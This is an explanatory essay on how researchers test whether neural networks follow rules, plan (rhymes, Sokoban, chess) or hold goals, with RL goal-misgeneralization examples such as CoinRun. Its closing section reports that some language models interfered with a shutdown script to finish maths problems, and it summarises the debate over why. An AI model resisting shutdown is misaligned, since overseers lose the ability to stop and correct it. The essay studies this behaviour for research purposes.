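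### How cues can give an exact answer

Suppose a model has three cues for solving 226 − 68. One favours answers between 150 and 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and the third favours answers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two cues. Their remainders are 2, 0 and 1, so only 158, the correct answer, fits all three.

The model doesn't need to know the answer to obtain these cues. The last digits of 226 and 68 determine the last digit of the difference. The two numbers leave 1 and 2 when divided by 3, and 1 − 2 is −1, which is equivalent to 2. Together, a last digit and a remainder after division by 3 pick out exactly one number from any 30 in a row, because 10 and 3 have no common factor. (The Chinese-remainder account of modular addition relies on the same fact.)

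The remainder cue also allows a rougher estimate of size. With last digits alone, the size cues must narrow the answer to ten numbers or fewer, which takes 40,000 size cues for numbers up to 999. With remainders as well, the size cues can leave as many as 30 candidates, so we can sort the numbers into bands of 15 instead of five and need only 4,489 size cues. The remainders require nine extra cues, one for each pair of remainders.

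Like the 500 cues for two-digit sums, such cues are exact over a limited range. The three studies may describe much the same calculation. The helix has circles that represent a number's last digits and a part that grows steadily with its size, and Haiku's two paths are split in a similar way. The researchers disagree about how fully the circles explain the models' addition, since Nikankin and colleagues argue that models also use many other kinds of cue.

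Different models may also add in different ways. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch to add numbers written as single tokens can use several strategies, and that how they encode numbers depends on the training procedure and on chance. Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task, instead of classifying language models as a whole.

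### What an algorithm would add

Even where heuristics give exact answers, they should differ from an algorithm such as carrying in how far they generalize, whether their steps have a fixed order, how much they reuse the same parts, and what mistakes they make.

A model that has learned to carry should be able to add numbers longer than those in its training, while one that relies on a fixed set of cues should fail. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, found that models were almost always right on sums no longer than those in their training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range of lengths the models could handle but did not remove the collapse. Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule would get worse gradually. However,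 the format can also cause a sudden collapse, as it did in Shintani's small networks.

Accuracy declined less abruptly in larger models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to add numbers of 1 to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, but not steadily. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it processes digits in groups of three. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better than the others, but the software it used supplied the rule.

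Carrying also requires working through the digits from right to left. According to *Close enough?* (2026), *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. The school method treats the digits separately too, but when researchers changed the activity of these circuits, the carries did not change as they should have. The evidence therefore supports separate treatment of the digits better than it supports carrying.

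Smaller models can learn to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small multiplication model that represents the carry explicitly when the numbers are in a suitable format. According to the paper, this is consistent with the heuristics in large models, whose training data never required systematic carrying.

A model that follows an algorithm should also use the same parts wherever the same step occurs. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, about 45 per cent of the units important for each operation were not important for the others. By contrast, in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez copied the parts of a small six-digit addition model into a larger model and trained it mainly on subtraction. The larger model used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

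Heuristics can be reusable too. Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in an academic citation, where the model had to predict the publication year of a journal's volume 36. The model added 36 to the year before the journal's founding, which ended in 9, and got 1995. When the researchers substituted a feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. The feature therefore isn't tied to one form of question, but it still supplies only the last digit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests for this kind of reuse across symbols, word problems and computer code.

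### Errors at borderline carries

The larger models' errors look more like those of someone who carries digits when adding. Bie and colleagues attributed 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's to two kinds of mistake. The model either misaligned the two numbers or got a borderline carry wrong, carrying from a column that added up to 9 or failing to carry from one that added up to 10.

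The borderline errors seemed largely independent. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, its chance of getting a sum with n such carries right is (1 − p)^n. In long random sums, about 19 per cent of columns are borderline, meaning they add up to 9 or 10, including any carry they receive. A model that misjudged one borderline carry in 50 would therefore get about 68 per cent of 100-digit sums right.

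A procedure that applies the right rule and occasionally slips would also make independent errors. But if the model carries column by column, there is no obvious reason for column sums of 9 and 10 to be harder than sums of 4 and 15. The concentration of errors at the boundary makes more sense if the model estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes such a mechanism, in which noise can push a carry signal over the threshold. Estimating would also help a model that writes its answer from left to right, because it must determine each carry before it writes the digits of the columns that produce it.

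Models may also change method with the length of the numbers. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested whether accuracy falls with length in the way expected if a model always uses the same procedure. The results for a Gemini Flash model and a DeepSeek model fitted this prediction, but those for Gemini Pro did not. When Gemini Pro was prompted to split the numbers into digits and follow a set algorithm, its results fitted too. This suggests that Gemini Pro normally uses different methods for different lengths, though a good fit doesn't show which method a model uses.

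### Addition written out in steps

A model that writes out its working can store a carry in the text. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies sums of two, four and six digits in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The model's developers released versions from three stages of its later training: after it imitated examples, after it learned from preferences between answers, and after it received rewards for answers that a program could check.

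Probes could read the carries from the activations about equally well in the first and last versions of the model. Dalton then tried to change a carry by swapping activations between sums, choosing cases where the swap should change only one digit of the answer. A variant of distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases for the first version and 8 of 64 for the last. Copying whole activations at the chosen layer and positions never produced it. These failures don't show that the model lacks a usable carry, because the carry may be stored in a form or place that the methods missed.

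The written working had a clearer effect. Among sums where both types of response finished, the last version was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it wrote out its steps. All three versions also did better when given the last version's working than when given working from either of the others.

Dalton next blocked the model's attention to particular steps as it continued. Hiding only the step that used a carry was little worse than hiding a random step, perhaps because the model could recover the carry from the step before. Hiding both the step that produced the carry and the step that used it changed the relevant digit significantly more often than hiding two random steps, at least in the last version. It also affected other digits, so the effect may not come only from the lost carry. A more direct test would change a written carry from 1 to 0 and check whether only the next digit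 changes.

A model that writes out its working could also combine a rule with heuristics. It could follow the carrying procedure in its text but use a bag of heuristics for each step, because each step is a small sum, such as 7 + 8 + 1, that cues can cover. The model would then be adding by rule over the whole text and by heuristics within a single pass through the network.

### Comparing quantities with units

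Sasaki and colleagues call a method a heuristic only if it sometimes gives a different answer from the correct rule. They tested whether seven newer models, from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, relied on specific cues when answering questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were usually right when the quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close.

The researchers then fitted formulas to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. These are the shares of the variation that three formulas explained for one Qwen3 model comparing metric lengths, where "close" means within a factor of about 1.6:

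| What the formula uses | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The true difference between the quantities | 69% | 2% |
| The exact differences in numeral and in unit | 71% | 6% |
| Only which numeral and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The coarse cues in the last row can't get every comparison right, but they predict the model's preferences far better in close cases. This is strong evidence for heuristics because the cues account for the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

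Sasaki and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to combine the difference in numerals from one question with the difference in units from another. The model's answers followed the combined values more often than when other variables were swapped. But the algorithm for these swaps adds the two exact differences, which always gives the correct comparison. The swaps therefore support the claim that the model treats numerals and units separately, but the evidence that it uses them only coarsely comes from the fitted formulas.

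The researchers do not claim to have found a unique mechanism. They also looked at examples from a Qwen3 model that writes out its reasoning. It often converted the units correctly, but for easy comparisons it sometimes wrote only that one quantity was clearly larger.

### Where the three kinds of evidence disagree

For two-digit addition, compression favours the rule, because stating the rule and listing a model's errors takes fewer bits than listing all its answers. A table of all 10,000 answers takes about 76,000 bits. The rule plus the list of errors takes about 4,200 bits for Llama 3.1, which makes 200 errors, and about 41,000 bits for GPT-J, which makes 1,950.

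Compressing the mechanism gives a different result. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected 4,587 units in GPT-J and described the input to each with a formula containing 27 adjustable numbers. That makes almost 124,000 numbers in total, which would take more space than the table of answers even at one bit each. The formulas recovered about 75 per cent of the performance that the units' real inputs gave. A shorter description of the mechanism may exist, but for now the short description "GPT-J adds" covers only what the model does.

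The interventions support the view that these models add using cues and circular representations of numbers. They have not revealed a carry that passes from column to column, although many of the errors that larger models make on longer sums are failures to carry correctly. The studies of errors and the studies of internal mechanisms mostly used different models, which may explain part of this disagreement.

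Researchers could reduce it by predicting the errors that an intervention will cause. For 226 − 68, weakening the size cue should produce answers such as 128 or 188, which keep the right last digit and the right remainder after division by 3. Someone who borrows column by column and forgets a borrow would answer 168 or 258. An answer of 168 would be weak evidence, because weakening the remainder cue could also produce it, but a forgotten borrow would be a poor explanation for a model that often answered 188.

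## Evidence that a model is planning

A network that plans computes its steps partly from a future outcome they should lead to, such as the last word of a line of verse or the square where a box should end up. In contrast, a network that adds by carrying computes each digit from the digits it has already processed. A planning claim therefore adds three conditions to the claim that a network uses some algorithm. The network must represent the outcome early, the representation must affect the steps in between, and changing the representation must change those steps.

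The alternative to planning is improvisation, which means choosing each step only on reaching it. Suppose a model must complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". If it improvises, it writes a sensible line and looks for a rhyme when it reaches the last word, whereas if it plans, it picks "rabbit" first and writes a line that can end with it. Either method can produce a good couplet.

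Heuristics can also look like planning. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a box in a corner without a target is stuck for good. A network that never pushes boxes into such corners avoids a mistake that might only matter 50 moves later, but it only needs a simple heuristic about corners to do this.

A network can contain information about its future outputs without planning them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although the sequence needs no plan. The paper distinguishes forward planning, in which an early representation of a word causes the model to write that word later, from backward planning, in which the representation also causes the model to write the words that lead up to it.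 For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may represent Austin immediately and use this later to write "Austin". This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise.

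When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended with "a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed too, because "like a" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

They then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem's second line was originally "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" it became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

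The carrot couplet provides evidence for all three conditions. The 70 per cent figure is weaker evidence because it only measures how lines ended. One line about a chatbot became "who tried to be helpful and green", which does little to prepare for "green". The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan. Since Anthropic has not released the model's weights, other researchers have had to look for the same mechanism in different models.

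### Criteria that a model can fail

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set two tests for whether a feature represents a planned word. First, the word must be among those whose scores the feature raises most. Second, suppressing the feature early must change the next word, change at least one word on the way to the planned word, and remove the planned word from the output.

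Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both tests at any point in the line. Some features responded to sounds and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". The features that favoured "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

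The same model sometimes met the criteria when it wrote code. One task was to sort pairs by their second element, using an instruction that ends in x[1]. Just before the model wrote the comma preceding this instruction, a feature already favoured the "1" that came eight tokens later. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. This may be planning, but the instruction is so common in code that a memorised pattern could also explain the result.

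The criteria can also miss plans. A model might plan a rhyming sound but not a specific word, and then have no feature that favours the word it eventually uses. In other cases, the evidence is inconclusive. If the future word is already in the prompt, for example, the feature may only reflect the prompt. If suppressing a feature makes the model produce nonsense, the loss of the planned word is only weak evidence of planning.

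### Steering rhymes in 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and called this kind of planning a universal mechanism.

Researchers steered a model from one rhyme to another by taking the average activations for lines ending in words like "pain", subtracting the average for lines ending in words like "sick", and adding 1.5 times the difference at a single position. One couplet began "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and the model's second line ended with "enduring every trick". After steering, it ended with "enduring sun and rain". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, although less well in a few that were poor at rhyming.

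This alone doesn't show planning. Changing the activations at "brick" is much like replacing the word, and a model that improvises would rhyme with the replacement when it reached the end of the next line. So Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words before the rhyme already favoured it. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, so that only the remaining words could favour the rhyme, and had the model complete what was left. Every model still produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

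That is much better evidence of backward planning. It isn't conclusive, because the steering may also carry some of the rhyming words' meaning. Lines that end in "night" and "light" probably share topics, and a change of topic could alter the middle of a line even if the model hasn't planned the end.

### Larger models prepare for more words

Hanna and Ameisen studied a simpler case in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. A model that reads "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", and it can't reliably choose "an" unless it already represents the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time.

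In the larger models, features for the noun were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases that a model had got wrong. Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the features raised the score of "an" directly, as part of a familiar phrase. When they held all the other features fixed, the effect became much weaker, so the noun features must have worked partly through later features concerned with the choice of article. The plan is only one word long, but it meets all three conditions.

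In couplets, the same models seemed mostly to improvise. Near the end of the second line, features that signal the end of a line of verse caused the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. Altering the sound features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases in the larger models. But the original middle of the second line was as likely to lead to the new rhyme as the middle written under steering. The researchers concluded that the models plan forwards but hardly backwards.

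Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models, so the disagreement isn't only about which models plan. They removed the first line before testing the middle of the second. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model could get the new rhyme from the first line whatever the middle of the second contained. This could hide a small effect of the middle. The middle of the line probably makes the rhyme slightly more likely in many models, but few of them depend on it.

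### The line break in Gemma-3-27B

If a model selects a rhyme at the line break, changing the activations there should change the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in 14 models from three families. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one line into the other. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the first line that supplied the activations when they were copied from every layer at once.

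| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the ten smaller models scored above 7 per cent at the line break. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations there in the largest model of every family, yet all except one of these models took the rhyme from the first line's last word instead. A researcher using only probes would have concluded that several models had planned the rhyme at the line break.

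In Gemma-3-27B, the effect moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads were responsible for most of this move. Copying only the information that these heads carried from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme 57 per cent of the time, while copying the output of randomly chosen heads never did. Size alone can't explain the difference between the models, since the Llama model is more than twice as large. Maar and colleagues had found that steering at the line break worked well in only two of their models, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2-9B.

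The experiment used only five pairs of lines and measured the rhyme, not the words leading up to it. It is therefore good evidence that Gemma-3-27B passes information about the rhyme through the line break, but weaker evidence that it chooses the earlier words in the line to lead to a particular ending.

### Jacopin's stress test

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) divides the Haiku finding into three claims: adding a feature for a new word works at only one position in the text, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. Only the first claim is compatible with improvisation.

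Jacopin tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and several publicly available tools for breaking activations into features, in seven combinations of model, tool and rhyme. The first claim held in all seven, but the effective position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. Random features also had their largest effect there, though it was far smaller. An intervention right before a word has the most direct route to that word, so a single effective position there is weak evidence of planning. The intervention made the new word likely enough to change what the model wrote in only two of the combinations.

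In these tests the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, so the model had nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore also ended the prompt at the line break, added the new word's feature there, and had the models write the whole line. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, 703 began with "around," but the rhyme at the end usually did not change, as in "Around the beach he soon found out."

In the raw count for this set, 38 lines ended in the new rhyme with the intervention and 21 without it, which seemed to favour planning slightly. But "around" itself belongs to that rhyme group, and some lines counted only because they repeated it or followed it with "found". Among lines that didn't contain "around", the count fell from 17 to zero. Jacopin recounted after seeing the results, so the recount should carry less weight than a test chosen in advance. However, no way of counting gave good evidence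 that the intervention redirected the rhyme.

The tools used in all these tests could have missed a plan, so the final test didn't use them. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break after that word with those from the other poem. The fourth line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

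### Why "not recovered" differs from "refuted"

Jacopin describes the second and third claims as "not recovered" rather than refuted. A failed test refutes a claim only if the test would have succeeded had the claim been true. The same applies to failures on unfamiliar inputs.

These tests have almost no bearing on the claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jacopin estimates that it is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the open models, and results from Hanna and Ameisen and from Ma and Rui suggest that large models can plan even when small ones do not. The methods also differed. The Anthropic researchers started from a finished line and traced which features had led to its last word, while Jacopin looked for features that directly raise the scores of rhyming words. Jacopin's search could have missed a plan in another form.

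The last experiment comes close to refuting the claim that Gemma 2 2B usually stores its rhyme at the line break in poems like these. Without the replacement, the model rhymed its fourth line with its third in 357 of the 1,260 cases. If the activations at the line break had controlled the rhyme, replacing them should have redirected a few hundred lines, but it redirected only 11. The design could have detected a rate as low as 1.4 per cent. The experiment doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere, such as at the last word of the previous line, which the replacement left unchanged.

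### Plans for moving boxes

Games allow a clearer test of planning than poems. A computer can check whether a plan solves a Sokoban level, and the plan may need dozens of moves. The network in these studies has three layers that run three times before each move. It learned through trial, error and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The training was "model-free", meaning that the designers did not build in a component to predict how the board would change.

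In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) counted a network as planning only if there was evidence that it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the next box would leave it and the direction from which the player would next enter it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the picture of the board, so most of the computation behind the predictions happened in the network. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the network seemed to form an obvious route, find it blocked, and replace it with a longer one, but they showed this only through examples and did not measure how often it happened.

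The researchers then designed levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. When they changed the third layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6 per cent. With random changes of the same size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. The probes' readings of the whole route also changed in the examples the researchers showed. The intervention therefore altered the plan as well as the next move, though these levels were much simpler than ordinary ones.

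In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Changing a box's direction through the probe worked 49 per cent of the time on average, or 82.5 per cent when they counted success in any of the three other directions and left out moves that would obviously trap the box. Changes that would make the level unsolvable seemed less likely to work, which a simple link from the stored direction to the next move would not explain.

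### Extra time to think

A network that builds a plan gradually should benefit from more computation before it acts. The 2024 study showed the network the same picture of the board six times before its first move, and the network solved 4.7 per cent more levels. Its predicted routes also became longer and more accurate during the wait. Levels it could solve only after a longer wait tended to have longer optimal solutions.

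The network apparently found a way on its own to gain time for planning. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. When the researchers made it wait six steps before moving, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced much of the walking. The plan's accuracy improved by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at similar moments in other games.

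Bush and colleagues found that, during training, the network began to benefit from extra time only once probes could decode its plans well. This is hard to explain with stored habits, which would give the same answer however long the network processed the board. Heuristics that gradually correct a rough route could explain it, but they would then differ from planning in how their parts are combined.

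### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's parts directly and found 59 "path channels", each a grid of activations with one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel means the box or player on that square will go right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. Part of the gap comes from the larger number of path channels, but doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3 per cent.

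Changing the player's direction through a channel also worked more often than through a probe (53 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent). The researchers attribute the difference to the probes having also picked up channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

The weights between the channels show how the plan forms. One group of weights extends routes one square at a time, forwards from each box and backwards from each target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the route and erase it so another can replace it. When two routes compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active after the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression.

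The 2024 study distinguished having a plan from search, which means generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. Its researchers reported with low confidence that they had found no explicit search, which left open whether the network searches. The later study answered this by finding competing routes and a way of choosing between them. But the network doesn't seem to calculate how good each route is, as a textbook search program would. It tends to prefer short routes because they join up first.

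The explanation also helped extend what the network could do. In 2024, with a new output stage that could handle larger boards, the network solved zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed on every larger one, however much computing time it had. The 2025 study multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4 so that long routes would not fade. The network then solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance is a reason to run this kind of test. This was only one level, but a collection of heuristics for small boards would be unlikely to work on one so large after such a simple change.

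### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines whether Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program based on a neural network when the paper appeared, plans ahead. The full program uses a separate search procedure to explore future moves, so the researchers studied only the network that suggests moves. This network could have learned to recognise good moves from patterns on the board, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, without considering what would follow. The researchers found that it looks ahead, but only in certain positions.

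Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How far it looks ahead varies greatly by position.

Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how preferences Leela learned in training can override the result of its look-ahead. An experiment that finds planning in some positions is therefore weak evidence about why the network made a particular move in another, and the same caution applies to Haiku's rhymes.

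### Behaviour, interventions and compression

Some tasks give better behavioural evidence of planning than others. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B both completed the same couplet about a carrot, apparently by different methods, so a good rhyme is almost no evidence of a plan. Choosing "an" before "accountant" is better evidence because the model has to produce the article before the noun. Performing better when given extra time is stronger evidence than either.

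Interventions provide the strongest evidence, because saying that a model is planning is partly a claim about what would happen if it represented a different outcome. The best experiments measure the intermediate steps as well as the outcome, but many of the rhyme studies measured mainly the last word.

Compression is currently the weakest of the three kinds of evidence for planning. A short description of a player's moves, such as "it is moving this box to that target", doesn't show how the player chose them. Counting bits can rule out some memorisation. The Sokoban network was trained on 900,000 levels with a median solution of about 30 moves. At two bits per move, a table of solutions would take roughly 54 million bits, more than the roughly 41 million bits in the network's 1.29 million 32-bit weights. But the network's success on new levels already rules out such a table, and neither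 the bit count nor this success rules out heuristics.

A short description of the mechanism would be much better evidence. The 2025 Sokoban study comes closest to providing one, because the same few groups of weights in the network extend, erase and select routes on every square of every board. The description is still partial. The researchers could not interpret 21 channels, and they did not measure how many corrections the description would need to reproduce the network's moves.

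## Evidence that a model has a goal

A model has a goal if it chooses actions because they lead to a certain kind of outcome, and would keep doing so if circumstances changed. Having a goal goes beyond planning, since a network can plan a route to one square in one game without our knowing what it would head for in the next. People usually want to know a system's goal so they can predict what it will do in untested situations.

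Claims about goals are harder to support than claims about rules. An experimenter can check a network's answer to 137 + 248 against the correct sum, but has no similar way to check which goal a network has. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese in a corner, it may be after the cheese or the corner, and we can't tell which from that run alone.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and training favours actions that lead to high totals. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse problem of working out the reward from the behaviour. This problem has no unique answer. For example, a reward of zero for every outcome makes all actions equally good, so it fits anything a system does.

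Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe two sources of this ambiguity that Amin and Singh had identified. The first is that doubling every reward never changes which action is best. This is harmless, because we don't need to choose between the original reward and the doubled one. The second is that two rewards can favour the same actions in every situation observed so far but different actions elsewhere, much as plus and quus agree on sums below 57. If the cheese is always in the corner, we can't distinguish a reward for cheese from a reward for reaching the corner, however many runs we observe.

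A system's failure to reach an outcome also doesn't show that it lacks the goal. A chess player who loses may have been trying to win, and a system may likewise have a goal but lack the skill to achieve it. This is again the problem of distinguishing competence from performance. A system may also keep its skills in new conditions but use them for something its designers never intended, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization.

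### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places. The trained model still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

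*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with the same kind of training got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent, because anything travelling right will often run into the coin. The difference of under four points may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive, not that it was seeking the coin.

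This is good evidence that the agent wasn't seeking coins, but it doesn't show what the agent was seeking instead. Langosco and colleagues considered two possible goals, moving right and reaching the wall, and made the end wall permeable to distinguish between them. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

Training also produced a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. So the critic and the component that chose the moves appeared to favour different outcomes, neither of which was the coin.

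Going through the wall fits either a goal of getting as far right as possible or a habit of pressing "right" and jumping when something is in the way. The tests with the moved coin and the permeable wall don't distinguish the two, but a level where the only route to the right-hand end starts with a long detour to the left could. An agent with the goal should take the detour if it is skilled enough to find it, while one with the habit should get stuck.

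More varied training reduced the problem. The agent went for the coin much more often when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere in a test level. The original failure came from training data that rewarded a shortcut, as it did with the networks that counted edges instead of finding paths.

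### Yellow gems and useless keys

Langosco and colleagues obtained similar results in mazes. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in its way. The training did not determine whether the target was a colour or a shape, so it would be odd to call either choice a mistake about the "real" goal.

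In another game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. The game also displayed the agent's collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach them. A goal of owning keys could explain the extra collecting, but it would give the agent no reason to chase keys it already had. Attraction to the picture of a key seems a better explanation in those cases.

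### When we know the goal but not the beliefs

Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* with a medical AI whose goal is to cure as many patients as possible. It has to choose between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. The AI knows exactly how often each treatment works and how this relates to blood pressure.

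Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug, which gives them all the blood pressure that only types 1 and 4 have naturally. The AI might have either of two beliefs about how the treatments work:

| Situation | Types cured by A | Types cured by B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second drug, either belief | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | B |
| Second drug, first belief | 4 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | B |
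| Second drug, second belief | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 4 | A |

The two beliefs give the same predictions when patients don't take the second drug, so no amount of data from that setting can show which one the AI has. If the AI prescribes A to patients on the second drug, an observer might wrongly conclude that it no longer wants to cure them.

Bellot and colleagues calculate that, given only the original data, the AI might believe that B's cure rate under the second drug is up to 40 percentage points lower than A's, or that A's is up to 80 points lower than B's. These limits widen if the AI has learned its own measure of health instead of the doctors'. If its measure agrees with theirs in at least 90 per cent of the cases where theirs shows that a patient is healthy, the limits become 64 and 82 points. If we assume no connection between the measures, the data impose no limits.

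Behaviour can still be useful evidence despite this result. If the new condition was already common in the data, an observer can sometimes show that the AI will avoid a certain choice, and data from several environments narrow the possibilities further. But if the AI learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how the AI will interpret the change, the observer can't rule out any choice, even with perfect knowledge of the AI's past behaviour.

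### Why some language models resisted shutdown

It can be hard to infer a language model's goal from a striking piece of behaviour. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models, partway through a series of maths problems, interfered with a script that was about to shut them down. This could be a sign of self-preservation, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation: the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which instruction took priority.

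In one set of tests, the models stopped resisting shutdown when told plainly that it took priority. They also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems, which counts against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, though a weak preference for survival remains possible. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but some models still resisted.

The two sides agreed more than it first seemed. One of Palisade's researchers replied that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and that the team had never attributed it to a general drive to survive. They still disagree about how worrying that is. Some AI safety researchers argue that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, so a model that resists in order to finish some maths problems is already reasoning in the way they fear. Nanda sees an important difference between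 a goal that comes from a model's instructions and one that persists across tasks, because a user may be able to control the first kind by adding a sentence to the instructions.

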